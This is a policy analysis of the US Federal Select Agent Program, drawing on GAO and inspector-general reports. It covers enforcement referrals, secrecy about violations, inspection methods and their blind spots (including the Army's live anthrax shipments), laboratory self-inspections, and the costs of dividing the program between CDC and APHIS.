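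### The 2017 criteria for referrals

GAO recommended in 2016 that the program adopt consistent criteria for referring violations and keep records of how it applied them. CDC's component worked with HHS's inspector general on criteria for referrals to that office and put them into effect in June 2017. That September, the whole program finalized guidance that ranks violations by severity and lists the enforcement options for each level. APHIS did not write separate referral criteria because its officials thought the joint guidance was enough.

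GAO called the guidance a positive step but noted that the program was still working on its documentation requirements. Those requirements matter as much as the criteria. If staff must record why they did not refer a case, an auditor can later compare the reasons given for CDC with those given for a university. Without that record, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision years later.

The new criteria govern only when the program refers a case, and the inspector general still decides what happens next. GAO's description does not suggest that they changed the policy against fining federal laboratories. GAO's penalty figures end before the criteria could have had much effect, so they cannot show whether enforcement became more even.

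### What the program keeps secret

The program does not tell the public or other laboratories where registered laboratories are, which agents they hold or the details of their violations. GAO found that the main reason was security. The law also restricts what anyone can force the program to release by requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act.

The agencies have described the law in stronger terms, telling the Center for Public Integrity that the 2002 act prohibits them from disclosing the locations of all the high-containment laboratories. But a protection against forced disclosure does not by itself ban voluntary disclosure, and CDC's own reviewers seem to have thought more openness was possible. An internal CDC report in October 2015 recommended giving the public access to inspection records, but neither agency had adopted the recommendation two years later.

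The security case for secrecy is strong for some information. A public list of addresses and agents would help a thief choose a target, and a report of a broken lock or a careless inventory could show the thief how to get in. The case is much weaker for a violation corrected years ago, and it hardly applies to a national total of penalties by type of owner. GAO published one such total without naming any laboratories. It reported that one of the ten sanctioned was federal.

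GAO noted that the Army institute, another federal laboratory at Fort Detrick and the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas already post information about their select agent research and incidents online. CDC officials suggested that other laboratories could do the same. Voluntary disclosure helps the public understand a particular laboratory, but it is a poor check on the regulator because each laboratory chooses what to reveal.

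Another argument for confidentiality is that publicity could discourage laboratories from reporting their own accidents. Edwin made a version of it in written answers to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee had asked whether it should judge the program by the number of thefts, losses and releases that laboratories report. He said no, because discouraging reports would leave the program with less information for preventing accidents. This is a good reason to protect laboratories that come forward, but a weaker reason to keep violations confidential when inspectors find them, because inspectors don't need laboratories to report those.

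The people GAO interviewed disagreed about how much the program should tell the public. Many laboratory representatives thought it shared the right amount, while some experts, officials and other representatives wanted more openness to build trust. Several representatives complained that journalists had wrongly described their defensive research as "bioterror" work. The representatives who preferred the existing arrangement may have been right about the risks, but they worked for the laboratories whose violations the program kept private.

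The program's first public annual report, issued in June 2016, gave general figures on registered laboratories and totals for potential losses and releases. CDC now lists ten annual reports, covering 2015 to 2024. It also lists yearly summaries, the latest covering 2025, that show how quickly the program issued its inspection reports but not what inspectors found at any particular laboratory.

Journalists have faced the same limit. The Center for Public Integrity took its figures on the 2016 suspensions from a special report to Congress, and could report how many laboratories the program had suspended but not which ones. Its readers therefore could not judge whether federal laboratories were treated the same as others. Britain, by contrast, posts its enforcement actions and prosecutions online.

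In its response to GAO, HHS pointed out that its inspector general posts information online about individual select agent violations that lead to fines. But the inspector general does not fine federal laboratories, so their violations would not appear there. Anyone who relied on those postings would see only violations by universities, companies and other non-federal laboratories, and could easily conclude that federal laboratories had none.

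The program could fix much of this without naming anyone. It has had a common scale for the severity of violations since September 2017, so it could publish a yearly table counting violations by severity, type of owner and penalty. CDC and APHIS own few laboratories, so the program might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying them. The table would still let outsiders see whether similar violations led to similar penalties.

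### Openness about risky pathogen research

The more recent evidence on secrecy comes from GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which examined how HHS reviews the risks of pathogen experiments before funding or conducting them. Much of this research falls outside the select agent rules, and GAO did not examine penalties. But GAO applied the same transparency element it had used to judge the select agent program in 2017, and found that HHS only partly met it.

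HHS publishes some results. The program's annual report shows how many restricted experiments laboratories proposed and how many the program approved or denied. HHS's preparedness agency also reports online what happened to four projects referred since 2018 that involved pathogens enhanced in ways that might let them start a pandemic. HHS accepted three after changes and did not fund the fourth.

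The department's agencies collected much more information than they published. In December 2024, they reported to the President's homeland security adviser on the risks they had found in "dual use" research, which could produce knowledge or technology that others might misuse, and on the measures to reduce those risks, but they did not give the public that information. National Institutes of Health officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 their agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the select agents covered by the dual-use policies.

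Security was not always the reason for withholding such figures. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish them because nobody required them to. CDC officials supported releasing general information, as long as HHS took security and proprietary information into account. They and officials at the preparedness agency suggested publishing totals, such as how many projects their agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of risk.

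HHS has asked more of some outside institutions. Since June 2025, the National Institutes of Health has expected institutions it funds for certain genetic research to post their biosafety committees' minutes online, including risk assessments.

GAO recommended that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but replied that a May 2025 executive order had suspended "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more dangerous, until the government revised or replaced its oversight policy. HHS promised to be open about the research and its safeguards once the new policy was in place. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

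## How thorough are the inspections, and do they look at the right things?

Inspectors checked many things at registered laboratories and always found something to correct. They were worse at finding some of the most serious failures because they spent much of their time reviewing records and counting vials, while the program left it to laboratories to determine whether their own procedures worked. Under this system, an Army laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria for 12 years.

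### What happens during an inspection

A renewal inspection covers every registered laboratory and storage area at a site and looks back over the previous three years. Inspectors read plans and records and go through the rooms with checklists. They interview staff to see whether practice matches the plans, and may also watch people at work. They count and examine vials and compare them with the inventory.

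At the end of an inspection, the team briefs the laboratory's managers on its "observations", the program's word for possible breaches of the rules. The laboratory then receives a written report with a reason for each observation and has 30 days to respond.

Most of the laboratory representatives GAO interviewed said the inspectors were competent and their reports were thorough and generally fair.

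The best figures on what these inspections find come from *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a study by HHS's Office of Inspector General. The office analyzed CDC's records of 500 inspections at 275 laboratories from 2013 through 2015. CDC inspected every laboratory at least once. It aimed to do a full renewal inspection at all 233 laboratories that stayed registered throughout, and did so at 227. Inspectors recorded 8,111 observations. Every laboratory had at least two, the median was 22, and one laboratory had 161.

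Biosafety accounted for 31 percent of the observations and security for 29 percent, with most of the rest concerning emergency plans, records and training. This is some evidence against the claim that inspectors neglected safety. But nearly three-quarters of the biosafety observations were departures from the standard federal biosafety manual or from National Institutes of Health guidelines. Counting such departures is a reasonable check on whether a laboratory follows accepted practice, but it does little to show whether the laboratory's own method for killing a dangerous bacterium leaves any of it alive.

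HHS OIG also compared announced and unannounced visits. CDC wanted about 30 percent of its inspections to be unannounced, but only 9 percent were in 2013 and 2014. The share rose to 40 percent in 2015. CDC officials said they had announced more visits in the earlier years because new regulations took effect in late 2012, and more of a laboratory's staff are present to learn about them when a visit is announced.

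It is hard to tell from the data whether making inspections unannounced helped. Among renewal inspections, the median unannounced visit produced 22 observations and the median announced one 13. However, only 11 of the 273 renewal inspections were unannounced, and CDC had no formal policy for choosing them, so inspectors may have reserved them for laboratories they already distrusted. Verification inspections, which check that a laboratory has fixed earlier problems, are a better comparison because the two groups were almost equal in size. The median was 9 observations for the 64 unannounced visits and 14 for the 66 announced ones. Nevertheless, the program decided in 2017 to make all verification inspections unannounced. That may still be right, since surprise visits are meant to let inspectors see the laboratory as it normally runs, and a longer list of observations isn't necessarily more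 accurate.

### When inspectors disagree

Some variation between inspections is sensible. A complex with many laboratories needs more inspectors and more days than a single room, and a laboratory working with Ebola virus deserves more visits than one holding a crop pathogen. In HHS OIG's data, laboratories received between 1 and 14 inspections over three years, and differences in size and risk could explain much of that range.

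Variation is harder to defend when it depends on which inspector turns up. Three reviews in 2015 and 2016 reported this problem.

The first was CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review of the agency's own component. CDC's director ordered it in the summer of 2015, and it recorded complaints from laboratories that inspectors differed in skill and approach. The reviewers proposed separating the checklist items that an inspector can settle by counting or measuring from those that require judgement, and concentrating training on the items that require judgement. APHIS's internal review of its own component followed in April 2016. According to GAO, the two reviews together found that inspectors had uneven knowledge of the regulations and took different approaches, both between the two components and within each.

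The White House collected similar complaints for the *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The committee heard from 118 people through two listening sessions and a public request for comments. They described inspectors from different agencies, or from the same agency in different years, applying different standards to the same laboratory. A laboratory could spend money to satisfy one inspector and then hear from the next that the change was inadequate.

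People who volunteer comments on a regulator are more likely to have a grievance, so the committee's evidence can't show how common this was. Better evidence came three years later. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) surveyed 24 of CDC's roughly 40 inspectors and 21 laboratories about one rule, which requires laboratories to inspect themselves every year. Ten of the inspectors said they and their colleagues applied the rule inconsistently, and 11 of the laboratories agreed.

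One reason competent inspectors might disagree is that the regulations are deliberately flexible, because they have to fit food manufacturers, hospitals and animal facilities as well as research laboratories. The National Science and Technology Council committee accepted that this flexibility leaves room for conflicting interpretations. Several laboratory representatives told GAO that inspectors had enforced their personal views of best practice as if they were rules.

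The other reason is that the program sometimes gave inspectors work outside their field. GAO found that APHIS had assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping into the environment. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017. An inspector in an unfamiliar area will probably rely on the checklist and may miss a fault that an engineer would spot.

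The program first addressed the loose rules. In 2015 it created a way for laboratories to request an official interpretation of the regulations, and it has published several. It also began to grade observations by seriousness. Laboratories had complained to the White House committee that inspectors recorded clerical slips and dangerous safety violations the same way, and the committee asked for defined categories within 120 days. The program had a draft by February 2016, roughly on time, but did not finalize the guidance until September 2017.

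A direct test of consistency would be to have two teams inspect the same laboratory separately and then compare their observations. CDC's reviewers, the White House committee and HHS OIG relied instead on what laboratories and inspectors reported. HHS OIG suggested rotating inspectors among teams, which would spread good habits and make disagreements easier to notice.

### The argument over counting vials

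Consistent inspections are of limited value if they check the wrong things. Many of GAO's experts and laboratory representatives thought inspectors spent too long on inventories, at the expense of other safety and security checks. Some representatives also complained about slow record reviews in which inspectors checked that a "Rob" in one document matched the registered "Robert" in another.

The main objection to counting vials, which GAO's experts raised, is that a thief can take a speck of a bacterium and grow more, leaving the vial in the freezer for the inspector to count. A correct count therefore does not rule out theft. A discrepancy is also weak evidence of theft, because the most likely explanation is a clerical error.

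The National Science and Technology Council committee agreed with this reasoning but still recommended keeping inventories. It argued that a laboratory ought to know which pathogens it holds and where, and that a database matching the freezer's contents is a sign of good management. The committee also said inspectors should only confirm that each vial or plate exists, and not ask anyone to thaw a frozen sample to measure its volume, because thawing could damage it.

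Toxins are an exception because they do not reproduce. A thief has to take as much ricin as they intend to use, so measuring what remains can reveal a theft. The rules therefore require laboratories to track quantities of toxins but not of living agents.

HHS OIG's figures fit the critics' account of what inventory checks find. From 2013 through 2015, laboratories under CDC's oversight reported 37 losses and no thefts. Twenty-four of the losses were inventory discrepancies, such as a vial listed in the database but missing from the freezer. Another was a missing infected insect, which CDC eventually attributed to a miscount. CDC made 44 referrals to APHIS and the FBI over those years, all about missing vials or how laboratories had used or stored agents. All 44 cases closed without criminal charges or any other penalty.

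Senior APHIS officials defended the program's approach, telling GAO that security was its mandate and that the program could lose sight of its original goals if it moved too far toward safety. British and Canadian regulators, whose systems grew out of laboratory accidents, concentrate on safety instead. But a security mandate doesn't justify counting vials in particular. If counting rarely catches a thief, inspectors concerned about theft would do better to spend the time checking who can enter the room and whether anyone works there alone.

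The officials also pointed out that security is easier to inspect than safety. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but it is much harder to measure whether people carry out a procedure safely when nobody is watching. This difference probably explains why the inspections developed as they did. However, an agency that prefers whatever is easy to check can end up thoroughly documenting things that hardly matter.

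A third reply was that no laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003. This could mean that the security measures work, or that few people with access have wanted to steal anything. GAO used the same fact to question the emphasis on security, because the recent high-profile incidents had all been about safety. The lack of reports is too weak to support either argument. If someone had taken a speck from a vial and grown it elsewhere, the inventory would still have matched and the laboratory would have had nothing to report, so a few thefts of this kind would not have changed the record.

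The program told GAO that it did not validate or verify laboratory procedures because that was the laboratories' responsibility. Officials added that they did not want to prescribe methods, so that each laboratory could choose the safety practices that suited it. A visiting inspector can't realistically repeat a laboratory's experiments, but the program could leave the testing to laboratories and still ask to see the results, as it already does with security plans. The Army's anthrax shipments showed the danger of having nobody outside the laboratory look closely enough at its procedures.

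### Twelve years of live anthrax shipments

The live anthrax shipments that the Defense Department discovered in May 2015 came from an Army facility in Utah. Staff there had treated the bacteria to kill them, and the recipients expected dead samples. A properly killed sample is not a select agent, so it can go to unregistered laboratories with no equipment for handling live anthrax.

The Defense Department spent 30 days reviewing its methods for inactivating anthrax and then, on July 23, stopped shipping inactivated samples. The Secretary of the Army extended the ban to all select agents and ordered safety reviews at Army laboratories that worked with dangerous pathogens, according to the U.S. Army investigation. *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016), by the Defense Department's inspector general, found that the department had also failed to keep up its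 own management and oversight of biosafety and biosecurity.

The Army investigation made 35 recommendations. By March 2018, the department reported that it had carried out 18 and was working on the other 17. But HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, reported that a later GAO audit found the department had no way to measure whether any of the recommendations had made its laboratories safer.

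Some of the experts who advised GAO in 2017 thought the program had contributed to the problem because its inspectors had put too little effort into checking that laboratory procedures were safe and effective. A little arithmetic suggests that inspecting the laboratory more often would not have been enough alone.

Suppose that an inspection has a probability *d* of finding a particular flaw, and that each inspection is independent of the others. The probability that *k* inspections in a row all miss it is:

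(1 − d)^k

Registrations last at most three years, so a laboratory registered for 12 years would have about four renewal inspections. In 2017, the program's policy was to add at least one verification inspection between renewals, which would bring the total to about eight if the program had followed that policy for all 12 years.

| Chance that one inspection finds the flaw | Chance that 4 all miss it | Chance that 8 all miss it | Inspections needed for a 90 percent chance of finding it |
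|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 percent | Under 1 percent | 4 |
| 30 percent | 24 percent | 6 percent | 7 |
| 10 percent | 66 percent | 43 percent | 22 |
| 2 percent | 92 percent | 85 percent | 114 |

If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw on each visit, doubling the visits from four to eight makes them much more likely to find it. If their chance is 2 percent because the flaw is not on the checklist, doubling the visits barely helps. They would need 114 inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding it, which would take 171 years at two visits every three years.

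The real position is probably worse than the formula implies, because inspections are not independent. Inspectors use the same checklists and have similar training, so whatever the first team overlooks, the next is likely to overlook too. One way to allow for this is to suppose that there is a probability *q* that the flaw lies entirely outside what inspectors check. The chance that all the inspections miss it is then:

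q + (1 − q)(1 − d)^k

The chance of missing a flaw can never fall below *q*, the chance that the checklist doesn't cover it, however many inspections there are. If the checklist has a 50 percent chance of covering the flaw, and each inspection has a 30 percent chance of spotting it if so, eight inspections would still miss it 53 percent of the time, and a hundred would miss it 50 percent of the time.

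The program did not verify procedures, so its inspectors very likely did not check a flawed method for killing anthrax. The wider record shows the same weakness, as the program initially overlooked more than half of the failed inactivations that GAO later identified.

In January 2017 the program revised its regulations to add requirements for how laboratories validate their inactivation procedures. This was the right kind of change, because it added a missing item to what inspectors check instead of adding visits. How much it helps depends on how closely inspectors examine the validation. A laboratory might test a small part of a batch, see no growth and wrongly conclude that the whole batch is dead. Asking how much of the batch the staff tested, and how long they waited for growth, might reveal the mistake, but an inspector who only confirms that a test record exists would pass the laboratory.

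### Smallpox in a storage room

Even a perfect inspection of every registered room would have missed the smallpox vials found in a Food and Drug Administration storage room in 2014. The program inspects the places where a laboratory has declared that it uses or stores select agents, and nobody had registered these vials.

Only the owners of the building could find this material. In August 2014, according to the National Science and Technology Council committee, the White House urged all federal agencies with infectious agents to pause work, account for everything they held, and register or dispose of any select agents they discovered. The White House also asked federally funded institutions to do the same voluntarily.

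The episode offers some support for inventories, because checking a freezer against a list is a good way to find forgotten material, though a poor way to catch a thief. But the check has to cover the whole building. The program's inventory checks cover only registered rooms, so they can find an extra vial in a registered freezer but not one in a storage room that no inspector has reason to open.

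### How well laboratories inspect themselves

The program's case for leaving procedures to laboratories depends on laboratories checking their own work properly. They must inspect every registered space at least once a year, while CDC's full inspection may come only every third year.

HHS OIG's 2018 study examined how well laboratories' self-inspections worked. The investigators chose 22 laboratories of different sizes and types, including some with a history of violations, and received usable answers from 21. The sample was not random, so the results describe only those laboratories. Eighteen of the 21 reported inspecting all the required areas in each year from 2013 through 2015.

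One of the other three had done no internal inspections, and said this was because its previous responsible official had not understood the job. CDC visited this laboratory only once in those three years, in June 2015, and recorded 55 observations, about four times the median for a renewal inspection. In 2013, the second checked the room where it stored select agents but not the two laboratories where people used them. The third skipped its 2015 inspection because of holiday scheduling.

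On average, a laboratory that did inspect itself recorded problems in about one of the ten areas of regulation that internal inspections should cover, while CDC recorded problems in five. HHS OIG found no case in which a laboratory recorded a problem in an area where CDC had found none.

Timing explains part of this, because 6 of the 20 laboratories with internal inspections did them after CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed the problems. The other 14 inspected themselves first, about three months earlier on average, and still missed problems. Staff may also have fixed some faults on the spot without recording them. But the laboratories' paperwork suggests that many never checked some areas, since it covered five of the ten areas on average and no laboratory's covered all ten.

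Fifteen of the 24 CDC inspectors surveyed said that laboratories' internal inspections were not always thorough enough, and six said they often found problems that the laboratory should already have known about. HHS OIG blamed unclear rules and too little training, and CDC agreed to clarify the requirement and train both its inspectors and laboratories. That should help responsible officials who do not know what to cover. It will do less about another cause that some inspectors mentioned, laboratories' reluctance to report bad results about themselves. CDC's inspectors read the internal inspection records when they visit, so a laboratory that writes down a serious problem gives its regulator evidence of it.

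### Risky laboratories and risky activities

In 2017, GAO recommended that the program identify the highest-risk activities and focus its inspections on them. CDC's reviewers had already observed in 2015 that select agent laboratories had no standard method for identifying their riskiest activities. CDC asked for an independent scientific review of risk assessment and an analysis of past inspections to find out which observations were associated with real danger.

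The analysis stalled. When GAO asked about it two years later, program officials said they lacked the tools and were waiting for a new database, but they gave no plan or date for doing the work.

Sandia National Laboratories completed the scientific review in December 2016. Earlier that year, its researchers presented preliminary findings in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), based on published research and interviews with program staff and laboratories. They found that people used "risk assessment" more as a loose idea than as a documented, repeatable method, and warned that a laboratory could decide what work it wanted to do and then write an assessment to justify it.

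The riskiest activities identified in the interviews were experiments with airborne pathogens, freeze-drying and work with primates. The interviews also suggested that written plans were a poor guide to what workers actually did. Most workers did not know what their laboratory's plans required, and the presentation quotes one remark, "ask 3 people, get 3 answers". If that is typical, an inspector would learn more from an hour questioning three technicians separately than from an hour reading the written plan.

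Sandia National Laboratories also reported that program staff wanted a tool that would combine a laboratory's agents, animals and existing precautions into one risk score, so that inspectors would know in advance where to concentrate. The program was already drafting its own scores. HHS OIG found that CDC's draft rated each laboratory's complexity, using factors such as size and biosafety level, and that CDC planned to use the score to decide when to inspect next. The draft left out whether a laboratory had previously reported accidents or faced penalties.

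By 2020 the program had adopted a system that scored laboratories by their registration and compliance. GAO lists its recommendation about risky activities as implemented, but scoring laboratories only partly addresses it. If the program uses the scores to decide which laboratories to visit more often, it raises the number of inspections, *k* in the formula above. GAO was mostly concerned with *d*, the chance that an inspector already on site will look at what is going wrong.

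The registration half of the score could help with this. A registration describes the work a laboratory does as well as the agents it holds, so a system that gave extra weight to freeze-drying, for example, could prompt inspectors to watch someone do it. But the compliance half depends on what earlier inspectors found, so a flaw they never look for does not raise the score. The Army's laboratory could have had a clean record on inactivation for 12 years because nobody was checking it.

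Accident reports, which HHS OIG suggested adding to the assessment, are also difficult to score. From 2013 through 2015, 74 of the 275 laboratories under CDC's oversight reported a total of 341 losses, releases and lesser incidents, only one of which made anyone ill. The other 201 laboratories reported nothing. CDC officials told HHS OIG that they worried more about laboratories that reported nothing for years than about those with many reports, because the former might be hiding accidents or failing to recognize them. Penalizing laboratories for each report would favor those that hide or miss accidents, but it would be unfair to penalize a small laboratory for reporting nothing if it had had no accidents. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory had left accidents out of its reports by comparing them with its maintenance logs and medical records and by asking its staff about recent spills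 and torn gloves.

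## What does dividing the program between CDC and USDA cost?

Dividing the program between two agencies left it without shared goals for about 15 years. It also left APHIS with an inspection office too small to have a specialist in everything it inspected. CDC and APHIS almost eliminated late inspection reports while the program stayed divided, so the division did not make those delays unavoidable. One benefit of the division is that it allows cross-inspection, which needs two agencies with their own inspectors.

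CDC and APHIS cannot end the division themselves, because Congress gave HHS authority over agents that threaten people and USDA authority over those that threaten animals and plants. GAO called the program "fragmented" because of this split. GAO uses the term whenever more than one agency works in the same broad area and service could be improved, so it doesn't imply that CDC and APHIS refused to cooperate.

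USDA OIG, the office that audits USDA from within, found that in the program's early years APHIS had also divided its own select agent work between its plant and veterinary services, with no official responsible for coordinating them. One reason was that officials did not believe any one person knew enough about both animal and plant pathogens. The same argument could be made for the split between CDC and APHIS. But by 2017 APHIS had a single director for both kinds of work, which suggests that a director doesn't need to know every pathogen if the staff do.

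### Two missions and two sets of measures

In August 2017 the program had no joint mission statement, strategic plan or workforce plan. Each agency had written its own mission statement. CDC's stated mission was to reduce the risk of theft, loss and release by monitoring laboratories and enforcing the rules. In its statement, APHIS described its staff as "dedicated to providing superior customer service" to protect animals, plants and their products, and did not mention enforcement.

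"Customer service" is an odd aim for a regulator, because its customers are the laboratories it may have to shut down. A laboratory would like quick approvals and short inspections, while its neighbors might prefer the opposite. Still, a mission statement is weak evidence of how inspectors behave, and the agencies' performance measures did not match their statements. APHIS tracked thefts, losses and releases, which were the outcomes CDC had named as its mission. It also tracked how it processed amendments to registrations. CDC's measures included infections caught in laboratories and the timeliness of inspection reports.

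Nobody could combine these measures. If infections fell at CDC's laboratories while losses rose at APHIS's, the two directors had no agreed way to decide whether the program was improving.

The agencies also planned on different schedules. CDC set goals each year, while APHIS had a five-year business plan, written in 2014 and updated in July 2017. Senior officials told GAO that the directors talked often. They said joint planning had been a lower priority than responding to the incidents of 2014 and 2015, carrying out earlier recommendations and building a new database. One senior CDC official said the program had always been in "reactive mode". The incidents may explain the delay after 2014, but the program had no joint plan in the decade before that either.

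### Money and inspectors

On paper, APHIS had more resources for each laboratory than CDC did. The table uses GAO's figures, and the ratios are simple division.

| | CDC component | APHIS component |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, fiscal 2016 | About $21 million | About $5.5 million |
| Laboratories it led, December 2016 | 238 | 38 |
| Budget per laboratory | About $88,000 | About $145,000 |
| Inspector positions, August 2017 | 51, with 7 vacant | 11 |
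| Laboratories per inspector | 5.4 per filled position | 3.5 per position |

These figures come from different dates, which matters because APHIS had only recently expanded its inspection staff. It had 7 inspector positions in 2015. With 38 laboratories, that would have been 5.4 laboratories per inspector, the same as CDC's later figure. Some of the complaints about overwork at APHIS come from an internal review in April 2016, when the agency had only begun to hire. But program officials told GAO that even with the new inspectors, the program might struggle to keep up its normal schedule while responding to another major incident.

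A count of registrations also understates APHIS's work, because its inspectors visit CDC-registered laboratories that hold animal or plant agents or belong to CDC. In 2018, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, APHIS carried out 18 of the program's 206 inspections alone and 39 with CDC, or 28 percent in total. By 2024 its share of inspections had risen to 39 percent, although it was the lead agency for only 16 percent of registered laboratories.

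All these visits left APHIS's inspectors less time to write reports, process amendments and answer laboratories' questions. The inspectors told GAO that they generally spent 50 to 75 percent of their time traveling. CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40 percent, while APHIS had no cap.

That difference is large enough to cancel APHIS's apparent advantage. If CDC's 44 inspectors traveled as much as the cap allowed, their remaining desk time equaled that of about 26 full-time staff, or one for every nine laboratories. If APHIS had filled all 11 positions, its inspectors' desk time equaled that of three to six full-time staff, or one for every 7 to 14 laboratories. At the middle of APHIS's travel range, the figure is also about one for every nine.

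APHIS's small size also limited its range of expertise, which is how one of its security specialists came to inspect ventilation systems. Inspecting a laboratory takes knowledge of many subjects, including ventilation, decontamination, security systems, large animals and new laboratory techniques. An office with 44 inspectors can have several people who know each subject, but an office with 11 may have one or none, even if it oversees few laboratories.

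A departure also disrupts a small office more. A new inspector needs six months to a year of training before leading an inspection, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's joint strategic plan (2018). One departure would leave APHIS with 9 percent fewer inspectors and CDC with about 2 percent fewer. The leadership of APHIS's component also changed often. Freeda Isaac led it in November 2017 and Adis Dijab led it a year later. Lisa Dixon became acting director in May 2019, and Jacek Taniewski took over that June, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2019). Samuel Edwin led CDC's component in both November 2017 and November 2018. The reasons for the turnover at APHIS are unknown and may have nothing to do with workload.

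The budgets allow a rough estimate of the cost of running a small second office. If APHIS had spent as much per laboratory as CDC, it would have needed about $3.4 million for its 38 laboratories. Its actual budget was about $2.1 million higher, a difference equal to 8 percent of the two budgets combined. Part of the extra money presumably paid for APHIS's work at laboratories registered with CDC, so duplicated management and administration at APHIS probably cost less than 8 percent. The estimate leaves out any duplicated costs at CDC.

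### Training that left out animals

APHIS relied on CDC for most training because APHIS's component of the program had no training coordinator. But CDC's training strategy did not specifically address APHIS's needs, and a senior APHIS official told GAO that CDC-led training had not explicitly covered how to inspect work with animals.

This gap also affected CDC's inspectors. They had been responsible for leading inspections of USDA's laboratories since March 2015, and a laboratory that infects cattle has hazards a microbiologist may never have encountered.

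Each agency began to fix its own part of the problem. CDC's strategy called for adding three full-time training positions to the one it had, and in August 2017 CDC was filling one of them. APHIS got money for a training coordinator and sent two inspectors for extra training on laboratories at the highest biosafety level. These steps were sensible, but GAO pointed out that the agencies had not always coordinated them. Two training offices could easily write separate courses on the same regulations, which could teach inspectors to interpret them differently.

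### How long laboratories waited for their reports

A late inspection report can delay repairs. Until the report arrives, managers may not want to pay for new equipment or rewrite a procedure, because the program might drop an observation or ask for a different remedy. In 2016 CDC took as few as 4 business days to issue a report and as many as 224, which is more than ten months.

When a violation is an immediate threat or shows that a laboratory needs systemic improvement, the Federal Select Agent Program now sends a separate notice within 10 business days, without waiting for the full report. It sent 10 of these notices to four laboratories in 2024, and two in 2025.

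For ordinary reports, the program's record against its 30-day target improved quickly.

| Year | Reports covered | Share issued within 30 business days |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | CDC only | 64 percent |
| 2016 | CDC only | About 73 percent |
| 2018 | Both agencies | 93 percent (CDC 95, APHIS 84) |
| 2022 to 2024 | Both agencies | 100 percent |
| 2025 | Both agencies | 88 percent (CDC 87, APHIS 91) |

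APHIS's earlier record is less complete. Its reports took 36 days on average in 2014, and some took more than 100.

Late reports seem to have been a problem of staffing and attention that either agency could solve alone. CDC began analyzing the reasons for its late reports in 2016, after its own internal review recommended it, and found that workload was one of the main ones. It issued at least 95 percent of its reports on time every year from 2017 through 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. CDC therefore fixed most of its delays before the joint strategic plan existed, while the program was still just as divided. APHIS's on-time rate rose from 84 percent in 2018 to at least 95 percent in 2019, the year the program began publishing both agencies' results together.

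In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports, 20 of them late. It blamed 19 of the delays on the lapse in government funding from October 1 to November 12, when both agencies limited their operations. It did not mention the staff cuts at HHS that year.

The dates support the program's explanation. The 19 reports took between 38 and 57 business days, and the lapse contained about 29 business days. If the whole lapse fell while staff were preparing each report, the reports would have taken 9 to 28 business days without it, which is within the target.

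The program also appears to have carried out fewer inspections. Adjusting the number of reports in the summaries for inspections near the end of each year gives about 195 inspections in 2024 and 169 in 2025. That is a 13 percent fall, close to the 12 percent of the year that the lapse took up. The staff cuts had no clear effect on the delays or the number of inspections. They could still have led to the loss of experienced inspectors or to less thorough visits, which these figures don't measure.

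The program had not routinely tracked how long it took to approve amendments to registrations, but laboratory representatives told GAO that simple changes took weeks or months and major ones, such as adding laboratory space, took a year or more. One laboratory said it lost a grant because the program took over a year to approve the research. Such a delay can harm safety as well as science if the laboratory is waiting for permission to move into a better room.

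### Inspectors from other departments

Federal agencies other than CDC and APHIS also inspect these laboratories. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security inspect laboratories they own or fund, and the Department of Transportation checks how laboratories package and ship hazardous material. From fiscal 2009 through 2011, the five agencies inspected laboratories registered with the program more than 800 times.

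GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) examined how often agencies repeated each other's inspections. GAO counted an overlap when more than one agency inspected the same laboratory on separate occasions within two years. It counted duplication when overlapping inspections covered the same activities. About 15 percent of the 374 registered laboratories had overlapping inspections, and these laboratories tended to be larger.

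GAO treated CDC and APHIS as one inspector because they manage the program jointly. The 15 percent figure therefore describes overlap between the program and other departments, and is not evidence against dividing the program between CDC and USDA.

The Transportation Department's inspections mostly checked different things from the program's. The Defense and Homeland Security inspections duplicated more of the program's work, because their inspectors, like those from CDC and APHIS, interviewed staff, read the same documents and counted the same inventories. Some agencies arrived before the laboratory had had time to respond to the previous inspection.

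In a survey of laboratories with overlapping inspections, 85 percent of which replied, laboratories reported that an average inspection cost them nearly $15,000 and took 380 hours of staff time, more than nine weeks of work for one person. GAO could not calculate how much of the cost came from overlap. Laboratories have a reason to emphasize the burden of inspections, but they also said that inspections helped them correct deficiencies.

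GAO saw no value in two agencies doing the same work. This is mostly right, though a second inspection can be worthwhile if the second team checks something the first does not.

GAO recommended that CDC and APHIS coordinate with Defense and Homeland Security, carry out joint inspections that produce a single report, train inspectors together and, where possible, accept each other's results. The program had already begun joint inspections with other departments in the fall of 2010, and it took part in 47 by March 2015, or about ten a year. It also trained the other departments' inspectors and signed agreements to share inspection data with five federal bodies, including Defense and Homeland Security. GAO closed the recommendations as implemented, but it did not report that any department had accepted another's inspection in place of its own, which would have saved laboratories the most time.

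### The joint plan, database and courses

CDC and APHIS started work on a joint strategic plan while GAO was finishing its 2017 audit. The plan covers fiscal years 2018 to 2021, but the Federal Select Agent Program (2018) didn't publish it until November 2018, after the first of those years had ended. It finally gave the program a single mission, to regulate the safe and secure possession, use and transfer of select agents. The mission no longer includes "customer service", but the plan still aims to increase laboratories' "customer satisfaction".

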